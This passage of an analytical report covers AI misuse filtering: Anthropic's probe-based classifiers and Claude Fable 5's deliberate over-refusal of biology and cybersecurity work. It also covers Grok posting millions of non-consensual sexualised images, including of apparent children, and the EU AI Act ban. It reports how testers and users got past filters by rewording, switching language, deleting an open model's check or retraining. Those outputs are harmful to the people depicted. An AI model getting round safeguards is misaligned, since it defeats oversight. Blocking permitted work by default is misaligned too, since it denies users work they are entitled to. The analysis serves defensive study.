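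To reduce computation, the researchers run a check that needs little compute before one that needs more. The first stage checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the second, which makes the decision. The first stage can raise many false alarms because a false alarm leads to another check, not a refusal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this method to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, which quickly discarded most of the irrelevant examples. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage checks only whether a conversation is about a sensitive topic such as biology.

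In Anthropic's final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already calculates while it writes. For a medium-sized open model, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word). A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. When the probe raises an alarm, the system combines both scores:

Final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

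Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2.0 and the classifier gives it −1.5, meaning harmless. The final score is 1.1 − 0.675 = 0.425. If the threshold were 1, the conversation would continue and the user would never know that the probe had flagged it. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Anthropic ran this system in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025. Out of every 10,000 queries, the probe passed about 550 to the second stage, and the system flagged five for refusal. The researchers compare four designs:

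| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025 design | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in computing. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run the model, down from 23.7%.

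The size of the drop in the refusal rate depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. But its rebuilt version of the 2025 design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the new design itself cut refusals by about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

The evidence on security is weaker than the table suggests. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the rate for the two-stage version without a probe, they would have found 1.7 on average, so the difference could easily be chance. Even at the rate for the 2025 design, they would have found only 3.7. Testers in the programme found no universal jailbreak for the final system. They had found none for the version without a probe either, but experts outside the programme found some using automated tools.

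### Why most blocked requests are harmless

The rarer harmful requests are, the larger the share of blocked requests that are harmless. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%:

- Harmful requests caught: 1,000 × 95% = 950
- Harmful requests missed: 50
- Harmless requests blocked: 9,999,000 × 0.5% = 49,995
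- Harmful share of blocked requests: 950 ÷ 50,945 ≈ 1.9%

A provider that suspended every user whose request the filter blocked would therefore punish mostly innocent people.

Moving the threshold changes both kinds of error. The middle row repeats the example, and the other two rows are also invented:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of blocked requests |
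|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 9,999 | 7.4% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.5% | 50 | 49,995 | 1.9% |
| Low | 99% | 2% | 10 | 199,980 | 0.5% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 150 more harmful requests but blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones, or about 267 for each additional harmful request caught. Lowering it again, from middle to low, catches only 40 more harmful requests and blocks about 3,750 more harmless ones for each. This second step may be worthwhile if the 40 requests could help someone make a biological weapon, but it is hardly worthwhile if they would only help someone write spam.

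A second stage improves the trade-off. Suppose the first stage passes on 98% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, and the second then blocks 97% of the harmful requests it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. Together they block about 951 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. Recall is the same as before, with a tenth as many wrongful blocks. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the second stage will often flag the same harmless requests as the first.

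At Anthropic's rate of 0.05%, 5,000 of 10 million requests would be refused. If 950 of those refused requests were harmful, as in the example, about four out of five refusals would still be mistakes.

### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately set filter thresholds that would block many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin", meaning a request must look clearly safe to get through. The company made the margin larger than for any earlier model because Fable 5 was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It also blocked almost all biology questions at first, which let it release the model for other work while it improved the filters.

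More than 95% of early sessions had no fallback, according to the Anthropic announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Users in the affected fields encountered fallbacks or refusals much more often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

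Three days after the release, the US government restricted access to the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software weaknesses. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same weaknesses. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it can't be compared with the 95% figure from 2025, which covers many kinds of attack.

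In August, Anthropic reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company rewrote the policy to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier. People could then ask about lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions. Anthropic checked that the classifier would still generally catch harmful requests but did not publish its recall, so outsiders can't tell how much protection was lost, if any.

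Anthropic still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, because the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons. In its guidance for Fable 5.2, released in November, Anthropic does not recommend the Fable models for professional biology research and tells users to expect frequent fallbacks on cybersecurity requests. The guidance does not include current fallback rates.

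### Who gets blocked by mistake

A false positive rate can be low on average but high for a particular group, as biologists found with Fable 5. The same can happen to minorities. People who describe abuse they have suffered often have to quote it, so a message asking for help with a racist letter may contain the same words as the letter. If the name of an ethnic group appears mostly in the harmful training examples, a classifier may learn to treat the name as a warning sign.

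To see how an average could hide this, suppose that 100,000 of 10 million harmless requests are about people's experience of racism. A filter wrongly blocks 10% of these and 0.4% of all the others:

- Requests about racism blocked: 100,000 × 10% = 10,000
- Other requests blocked: 9,900,000 × 0.4% = 39,600
- Overall false positive rate: 49,600 ÷ 10,000,000 ≈ 0.5%

The overall rate is almost the same as in the earlier example, but people who write about racism are 25 times as likely to be blocked. CDT and Data & Society warn about filters that remove a disproportionate share of LGBTQ+ images from training data, which leaves the model with less information about the group. A chatbot filter affects members of the group directly by blocking their requests for help.

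A provider can look for this problem by writing harmless test requests, changing only the group they mention, and comparing the scores. It should also collect real examples from members of those groups, since a test that only swaps group names will miss differences in dialect or in how people discuss their own group. If the provider finds a disparity, it can add the wrongly blocked topics to the permitted list and retrain the classifier, as Anthropic did for biology. Raising the threshold for everyone would also reduce wrongful blocks, but it would let through more real abuse, some of it aimed at the same group.

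### Why discrimination is harder to filter than weapons

Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever receives them, so filtering requests for them doesn't require knowing the user's purpose. Whether a request leads to discrimination, as in the recruitment and surveillance cases, usually depends on the user's purpose, the setting, and what the user does later.

A provider could still write a policy against discrimination and train a filter on it. The policy might forbid ranking tenants by ethnic origin but allow questions about discrimination law or the fairness of a shortlist. Such a filter would be worth having because it would catch people who state their aim openly.

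Suppose 2,000 employers ask a chatbot, in identical words, to list the languages each job applicant speaks, which is a possible proxy for ethnic origin. Most are looking for a translator, but ten want to exclude immigrants. A classifier gives identical text the same score, so the filter can only block all 2,000 requests or none, and neither a different threshold nor more training data would help. The people who label the training examples can't tell which ten employers have the bad motive either, because they see the same text.

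Cybersecurity has a similar problem. In its published policy for Fable 5, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to harmless ones such as debugging. Activities such as penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its systems to find weaknesses, fall in between. Anthropic writes that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It blocks most of the riskier requests until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

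That solution would not work for discrimination. Anthropic can block most penetration testing because relatively few customers need it, but a provider can't block every request to summarise a CV or draft a rejection letter. Falling back to a weaker model wouldn't help either, because a model that is less useful for making weapons can still summarise CVs well. Checking users' identities is also less informative, because the person who discriminates may be a genuine employer who is entitled to see the applications.

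Discrimination can also involve several requests that are ordinary on their own. For example, the secretary of a tennis club might want fewer members from a local immigrant community. On Monday the secretary asks a chatbot to sort the membership applications by neighbourhood. On Wednesday the secretary asks for a rule that every applicant needs a sponsor who has belonged to the club for ten years, and on Friday for a polite rejection letter. Many clubs have sponsorship rules and send rejection letters. These requests are discriminatory because the secretary chose the rule to keep out these applicants, but the secretary may never have typed that purpose.

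### Can an imperfect filter still be useful?

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no filter can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones if the filter is much less powerful than the model and cannot see its internal workings. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. It uses models designed for the purpose, so it shows that such filters cannot be guaranteed to work for every model, but not how much a filter on Claude would miss. Anthropic's probe reads the model's internal calculations, so the proof does not apply to it.

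When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it wrote that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. It argues that a filter still makes misuse slow and expensive, and that other safeguards can catch some of what gets through. A tester took about 30 hours to find the one serious weakness in the 2026 system. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

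Making harmful answers harder to get matters most when a project requires many of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a scientific process. For a process with ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They acknowledge that real steps are neither independent nor equally difficult. A determined attacker could also try again or find some answers elsewhere.

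This argument is much weaker for discrimination. An employer who wants to exclude immigrants may need only one answer, and could sort 50 applications by hand if the chatbot refused. A refusal might still deter an employer who had not realised the request was unlawful, particularly if the chatbot explained why. The refusal would also leave a record, which could later help an applicant prove that the employer wanted to exclude immigrants.

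### Checking answers, conversations and accounts

Sharma and colleagues measured how much each check contributed, using a sample of the testers' requests. With only Claude's own safety training, about 14% of attacks succeeded. Adding an input filter reduced this to 2%, and adding an output control as well reduced it to 0.5%. The input filter therefore accounted for most of the reduction, but these figures come from tests of the prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic.

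Anthropic's output control scores the answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway through, so the user may already have read the beginning. It could catch a discriminatory shortlist that gives "not a native speaker" as the reason for every rejection, but not one that gives plausible reasons. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. To recognise the harm, a checker would have to work out what would happen if the company followed the plan.

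A check on the whole conversation can use more context. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how Claude now assesses the conversation after each of its replies. Claude records whether a request may be harmful, the kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and adds only a few words.

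On Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of those it considered high priority, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures don't account for harm that both classifiers missed. A 1% false positive rate would be too high for automatic blocking, because it would wrongly block about 100,000 of every 10 million harmless conversations, but it is more acceptable for choosing which conversations to examine further. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found.

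OpenAI has also tried to make the chatbot itself better at judging context. It reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in severe cases where the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request, and that it refuses fewer harmless requests. This could help if the tennis club's secretary mentioned the immigrant community on Monday and asked for the sponsorship rule in the same conversation, but not if the secretary started a new conversation each day and never mentioned the community.

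A provider has to examine the whole account to connect separate conversations, which requires keeping more customer data. Some business customers don't allow Anthropic to retain their conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November the company began a public test of a tool for these customers, which looks for misuse spread across many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud. Such a tool might have let Microsoft investigate Unit 8200 without keeping copies of its files, although a customer that controls the data may also be able to obstruct the investigation.

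Investigators still need to know what to look for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. Its seven categories of harm do not include discrimination in jobs, housing or services. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases, so this omission does not show that nobody used Claude to discriminate.

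## Grok and sexualised images of real people

In December 2025 and January 2026, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted millions of sexualised images on the social network X, many of them edited from photographs of real people. When a chatbot edits a photograph of a dressed woman to show her in underwear, its provider can compare the two images. They give the provider more information for detecting misuse than a request to summarise a CV does, but they don't show whether the woman agreed. xAI could have foreseen this misuse of Grok and could probably have prevented most of it without knowing who had consented.

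### The image-editing feature

xAI owned X and had built Grok into it in December 2024. Any user could mention Grok's account in a reply and receive a public answer in the same thread. In late December 2025 the company let all users generate and edit images this way, including photographs that other people had posted.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain that people who made sexualised images of real people previously had to find a suitable tool, obtain a photograph, make the image in private and then publish it somewhere else. On X, a single public reply replaced these steps, and the result could appear under the victim's own post.

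Users asked Grok to undress people more and more often during December, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine. Musk's post probably helped spread the idea, though the feature was so new that its use might have grown quickly anyway.

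### Warnings before the release

Product-safety law expects manufacturers to learn from misuse of similar products, and xAI had many examples available. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that apps that undress people in photographs had been known since 2019. At its peak in 2023, one forum for sexual deepfakes (realistic AI-generated fakes) hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people.

xAI had also taken steps of its own that should have alerted it. In August 2025 it introduced "Spicy Mode", which let users make adult content, including nudity, on Grok's website. It had signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which lists child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images among the risks to identify. On 28 December Grok's account posted an apology for sexualised images of two young girls. A chatbot's apology doesn't prove that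 any manager knew about the images, but anyone at the company could have read it.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms such as X to assess the risks of their services. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) states that none of the three annual reports X had published assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that X should have included Grok, either as part of its own service or as a related system.

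AI Forensics calls the incident foreseeable misuse because users did not have to bypass any protection. The AI Act's definitions suggest that adult content was part of Grok's intended purpose, since xAI advertised it, but that undressing real people without their consent was misuse, since X's rules forbade it. A provider that advertises adult content should expect some customers to try to undress real people without their consent.

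### Four estimates of scale

Researchers outside the company had to estimate the number of sexualised images from what Grok's account posted publicly. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images for AI Forensics and classified them with one of Google's Gemini models. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images, and The Decoder reported its counts in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed 24 hours of images for Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

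| Estimate | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% of 20,000 images |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of 4.4 million, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% of 4.6 million, or 3.0 million |
| Oh | 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | About 6,700 an hour |

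The two totals are closer than they look. CCDH's total included men and children and covered two more days, and its figure for women alone was almost two million, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualised images*. With a random sample of 20,000, the sampling error in CCDH's total would typically be only about 30,000 either way.

The definitions matter more. CCDH counted anyone in swimwear or underwear, so a joke picture of a politician in swimming trunks would count as sexualised. None of the four estimates measured consent, and some users were editing pictures of themselves. That was probably not typical, because about 95% of the posts mentioning Grok in Bouchaud's sample were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to someone else. These figures cover all mentions of Grok, including ordinary questions. The estimates also leave out images people made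 privately in Grok's app and on its website, so they do not show the full extent of the misuse.

### Whom users targeted

In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women. The median apparent age in the images was 22.5 for women and 31.5 for men. Only 6% of the images showed a recognisable public figure, so most of the people in them were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. *Grok’d*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), examined 1,625 abusive requests from one day in January. Of these, 72% concerned women, and almost all of those were sexualised. CIR chose only abusive requests, so its figures describe the victims but can't measure how common the abuse was.

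CCDH identified 101 sexualised images of apparent children, about 0.5% of its sample, and estimated a total of 23,338. Because the count is small, sampling error alone puts the total anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age would widen that range. Bouchaud reports that 2% of images showed people who looked 18 or younger, but that figure includes innocent pictures. A manual check of those images found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal clothing. Gilmour (2026) reports in *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* that 29 of CCDH's 101 images were still public on 15 January.

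### The restrictions and what tests found

X first limited who could use the feature, and about a week later limited what users could do with it. Sources differ by a day on both dates.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Acted on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January | Only paying subscribers could generate or edit images through Grok's X account | Access | Subscribers could continue |
| 14–15 January | Nobody could use the X account to edit real people into revealing clothing | Input, and possibly output | Grok's app and website were not covered |
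| 14–15 January | X said it would block such images where they are illegal | Access, by location | Protection depended on local law |
| By June | Further filters on Grok's own services | Input or output | Some users still got round them |

The payment requirement greatly reduced the number of images, and nearly everyone who still made them was a paying customer. According to AI Forensics, verified users accounted for 22% of image generations before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. Payment details can make an abusive user easier to trace, but they don't prevent that user from making an image.

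By 13–14 January, around the time X announced its editing rule or slightly before, the share of images with minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10%. A payment requirement reduces the number of images but does not necessarily change what they show, so X had probably already started filtering. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's X account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of people in slightly less revealing clothes. This suggests that the filter targeted particular garments more than the sexualised effect.

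For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested Grok after the new limits by asking it to edit photographs in invented situations. According to the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests, and in 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had said that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Five days later it did so for 29 of 43 requests, even when the reporters said explicitly that the person had not consented. The fall from 82% to 67% could be chance in samples of this size. The reporters wrote the requests to test the limits, so these figures do not measure how often ordinary users succeeded. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests.

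Grok's public account on X had largely, but not completely, stopped producing such images by then. Fontana and colleagues studied 50,041 public conversations from 19 February to 27 March in which Grok had generated an image. In 1,526 of them, or 3.05%, a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and received one. The researchers used an AI model to find likely cases, and one person then checked them. If even one in 100 of the conversations the model did not flag was also such a case, the true share would be about 4%. This share is not comparable with CCDH's 65%, because CCDH counted anyone in revealing clothing, whatever the user had asked for.

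The 1,526 cases came from 839 users. If X had suspended each user after their first case, and none had opened another account, 687 cases (45%) would not have happened. Account monitoring could therefore have prevented many of the images that the filters missed, although it would not have protected the first person each user targeted.

In June WIRED found that Grok's website still hosted sexualised deepfakes of famous women, as IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports. Researchers told WIRED that the filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and some users complained online about the tighter moderation.

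### What the system has to judge

To block only the harmful edits, a provider's system would have to judge four things.

The system has to decide whether a picture shows a real person and whether the edited version shows the same person. The people who labelled conversations for Fontana and colleagues could see the images and still sometimes disagreed about both questions.

**Consent.** A woman could upload her own holiday photograph and ask to see herself in a new swimsuit. Her former partner could upload the same photograph with the same request, and a filter would have to treat the two alike. In the study of X, users presented themselves as the person in the picture in 57 of the 1,526 cases, but nobody could check whether that was true.

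Age is hard to judge from an image because some adults look like teenagers and some teenagers look like adults. A provider can reduce the risk of producing sexualised images of children by refusing to sexualise anyone who might be under 18, though this will also block some images of adults. It could hardly justify a looser rule that let through sexualised images of some children.

A swimsuit that would be ordinary in a holiday picture may be humiliating when a stranger adds it to a photograph from work. Nudity is also too narrow a test. AI Forensics gives the example of an image edited to remove a Muslim woman's hijab, which could violate her dignity without containing anything a nudity filter would detect. Fontana and colleagues found that three quarters of the cases combined two or more kinds of edit, many of which looked harmless on their own. An input filter that checks only text will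 miss some of the worst cases, so a system has to assess the original photograph, the whole conversation and the finished image together.

Their results give a rough idea of how well software can do this. The AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and the human reviewer rejected 1,117 of those flags. If X had used that model to block images, it would have wrongly stopped about 2.3% of the other image conversations. That would annoy some users, but losing an edited picture usually matters much less than losing an answer to a medical question.

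### Choices within the company's control

Despite these difficulties, xAI didn't have to release the feature as it did. A provider that can't recognise consent can refuse to sexualise any photograph of a real person. Three competitors refused Reuters' requests, which suggests that the restriction was technically feasible. It would stop the woman with the new swimsuit and some businesses, such as swimwear shops, from editing the images they want, but it would leave almost every other use of an image editor intact. The same approach fails for discrimination because a provider can't stop summarising CVs.

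Unlike most chatbot companies, X could also see who had posted a photograph and who was asking to change it, which gave it some evidence about consent. It could have refused to edit another user's photograph unless that user had allowed it. Someone could get round this rule by saving the photograph and posting it again, but it would have stopped the simplest form of abuse, in which a stranger asks for the edit directly under the victim's post. Showing results privately first would also have meant that images were not published automatically, although they would still have been made.

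The AP report *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which Virginia's attorney general alleges that the company chose weak safeguards to attract users. According to the lawsuit, Grok's published standing instructions told it to "assume good intent", placed few limits on sexual content, and stated that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean that someone was under age. Such instructions are a poor default for a chatbot that edits photographs of strangers, though they might be reasonable for one that writes fiction.

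Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to reported internal documents that Vergnolle cites. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. A larger team could have tested the feature on photographs of real people before release, though it might not have solved the problem of consent.

The company could also have switched the feature off while it worked on a remedy. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted an average of about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day between 31 December and 8 January. Each day of delay therefore did a large and fairly predictable amount of harm.

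### The company's position

Musk wrote on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI's terms also make users responsible for what they generate. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that the company sued a South Carolina man in July for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, its first lawsuit of this kind.

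xAI now belongs to Musk's company SpaceX and has renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. In November 2026 it called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place in Grok. It said it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it acts against their accounts and informs the police.

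People who make these images are responsible for what they do, but that does not settle whether the provider should have foreseen the misuse. A machine manufacturer still has to plan for workers who tape down a safety switch against orders. AI Forensics also found that simple requests were enough to produce the images, which fits poorly with the company's account.

### Investigations and lawsuits up to December 2026

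The European Commission ordered X in January to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and soon afterwards opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act. It had not announced an outcome by 3 December. Vergnolle regards the case as a test of the law, since nobody seriously disputes that child sexual abuse material is illegal. A separate EU ban on AI systems that make such images, covered in the next section, began to apply on 2 December.

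The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, shows that the case is still open and now focuses on X's duties to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding by then. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, is conducting its own investigation, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

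EU and UK platform laws both leave gaps in their coverage of Grok. Ofcom decided in February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory decisions. The UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the web or produces pornography. AI Forensics pointed out in January that the EU's Digital Services Act applied to X but not to Grok's separate website and apps. Pressure on X alone could therefore move the misuse to places where outsiders can see less of it.

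Other governments acted in January. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok ten days later, and California's attorney general began an investigation on 14 January. Victims have also sued. Three teenagers in Tennessee brought one case, and Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that abusers had used school photographs of one of them. *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes other lawsuits in which adults say that Grok made naked images from childhood photographs of them.

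Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and a court order barring more. It also argues that X misled the public in January about its new safeguards. The court can consider that claim by looking at what X promised, without first deciding who is responsible for each image. Reuters' tests seem to support Virginia. X could answer that its promise concerned Grok's account on X, where sexualised images had become much rarer. But Fontana and colleagues were still finding them there in March.

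## The EU ban that depends on foreseeable misuse

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break the ban without wanting anyone to make such images, if it should have expected users to do so and did too little to prevent it. The European Parliament and Council added the ban to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices, in the months after users used Grok to digitally undress people.

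The ban applies to every AI system, whether or not it is high-risk, so it covers the general image editors and chatbots that Article 9 leaves out. To comply, a provider also needs safeguards that work, not just a written assessment of misuse.

### What the ban covers

Article 5(1)(ba) covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity. Consent counts only if the person gave it explicitly for that particular use of AI, so a woman who posed nude for a photographer has not thereby agreed to let someone generate new pictures of her.

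Under Recital 12 of the amending law, intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The recital applies "realistic" to the person and not the setting, so the ban covers a believable nude picture of a colleague on the moon but not a cartoon. Under Article 5(1b), an edit that changes neither the exposure nor the sexual activity, such as brightening an existing nude photograph, does not count as manipulation.

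The ban does not cover partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. Many of the Grok images showed people in bikinis or underwear, so the ban would not have covered them unless they also revealed intimate parts. It also would not cover editing a picture to remove a Muslim woman's hijab.

Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 EU directive, regardless of consent. An exception applies where national law recognises a legitimate reason, such as police investigations or red teaming to check whether a system complies with the ban.

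### The test for providers

Article 5(1a) bars a provider from placing a system on the EU market or putting it into service in two situations. The first is when the system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. The provider's advertisements and instructions count as evidence of that purpose, as they do elsewhere in the Act. An input filter is no defence in this situation.

The other situation concerns systems with a different purpose, and an authority has to establish several things:

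- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the prohibited material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- Users can get this outcome without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that someone has observed or reported.

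The Act does not define "reproducible". The term presumably excludes a result that nobody can obtain again. If a user finds a phrase that makes the system undress the person in one photograph, and the phrase also works on the next ten, the outcome is clearly reproducible.

"Significant technical modification" has no definition either. Rewording a request does not modify the system, while retraining a model on thousands of sexual images probably is a significant modification. Much of the uncertainty about open models concerns changes that fall between these two.

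The last condition combines prevention and correction, so a provider seems to need both. A company with an excellent filter but no way for victims to report images would be taking a legal risk, because it could not correct misuse that only the victims know about.

### What makes safeguards adequate

Under recital 12, safeguards must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the prohibited material. Because this must be demonstrable, a provider should keep its test results. The provider must also account for foreseeable attempts to bypass the safeguards that need no significant technical modification.

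The recital lists measures that a provider could use. The examples here are for an invented image generator:

| Measure | Example | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Remove sexual images from the training data | Training |
| Refusal training | Teach the model to decline to undress people | Training |
| Safe prompt design | Forbid sexual edits of real people in the standing instructions | Model's instructions |
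| Runtime prompt guardrails | Block a request to remove someone's clothes | Input |
| Content classification and filtering | Score the request, the uploaded photograph and the result | Input and output |
| Output controls | Check the finished image for nudity before the user sees it | Output |
| Usage restrictions | Allow no edits of photographs that other people posted | Product rules |
| Abuse detection | Find accounts that keep rewording a refused request | Account |
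| Notice and action | Let a victim report an image, then remove it and close the gap | After the harm |

Of the listed measures, only the prompt guardrails and part of the filtering are input controls. The list is not compulsory, and a provider could comply with a few strong measures. But a provider that checks only what users type would have to show that this is enough, even though an innocent request can produce a nude image. If the provider keeps control of the system, for instance by offering it through a website, recital 12 suggests that it could also track and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law.

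The reference to the state of the art means that each provider is judged against what its competitors can do. Three of Grok's competitors refused the requests that Reuters used to test Grok, so a provider whose product accepted them today would struggle to argue that nothing better was available. The standard also rises over time, so a filter that was adequate in 2026 may not be in 2028.

### An undressing app, a hosted generator and an open model

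Suppose a small company sells an app with the slogan "See anyone without clothes". Generating the prohibited images is the app's intended purpose, so the ban applies however good its other safeguards are. Asking users in the terms of service to obtain consent would not help, because the company advertises the app as a way to undress anyone.

The answer is less certain if the company sells a similar tool to adult performers who want nude pictures of themselves. Under Recital 12, such a system should be able to collect the depicted person's consent reliably and demonstrate it. A checkbox for the uploader would hardly be enough, since a former partner could tick it too. The company could require the person in the photograph to prove their identity and confirm the request on camera. It is not settled how strict these checks have to be.

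A second company runs a general image generator on its website. Its only safeguard is a list of blocked words such as "nude" and "undress". Users soon get around the list by asking for a woman "wearing only a necklace" or by writing the request in another language. The company almost certainly breaks the ban. It did not intend this use but could easily have foreseen it, and these workarounds succeed repeatedly without any change to the system. It also checks only requests, while other companies check finished images as well.

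The company would have a better defence if it had trained the model without nude images and the model could not produce realistic intimate parts. The prohibited material might then not be a reproducible outcome, even with a weak word list. The company would still need evidence of this, because a model can sometimes combine things it learned separately.

A third company publishes an image model that anyone can download. The company removed sexual images from the training data, trained the model to refuse, and included a program that checks each picture. One user deletes the line of code that runs the check. Another retrains the model on pornography and publishes the new version, which thousands of people download.

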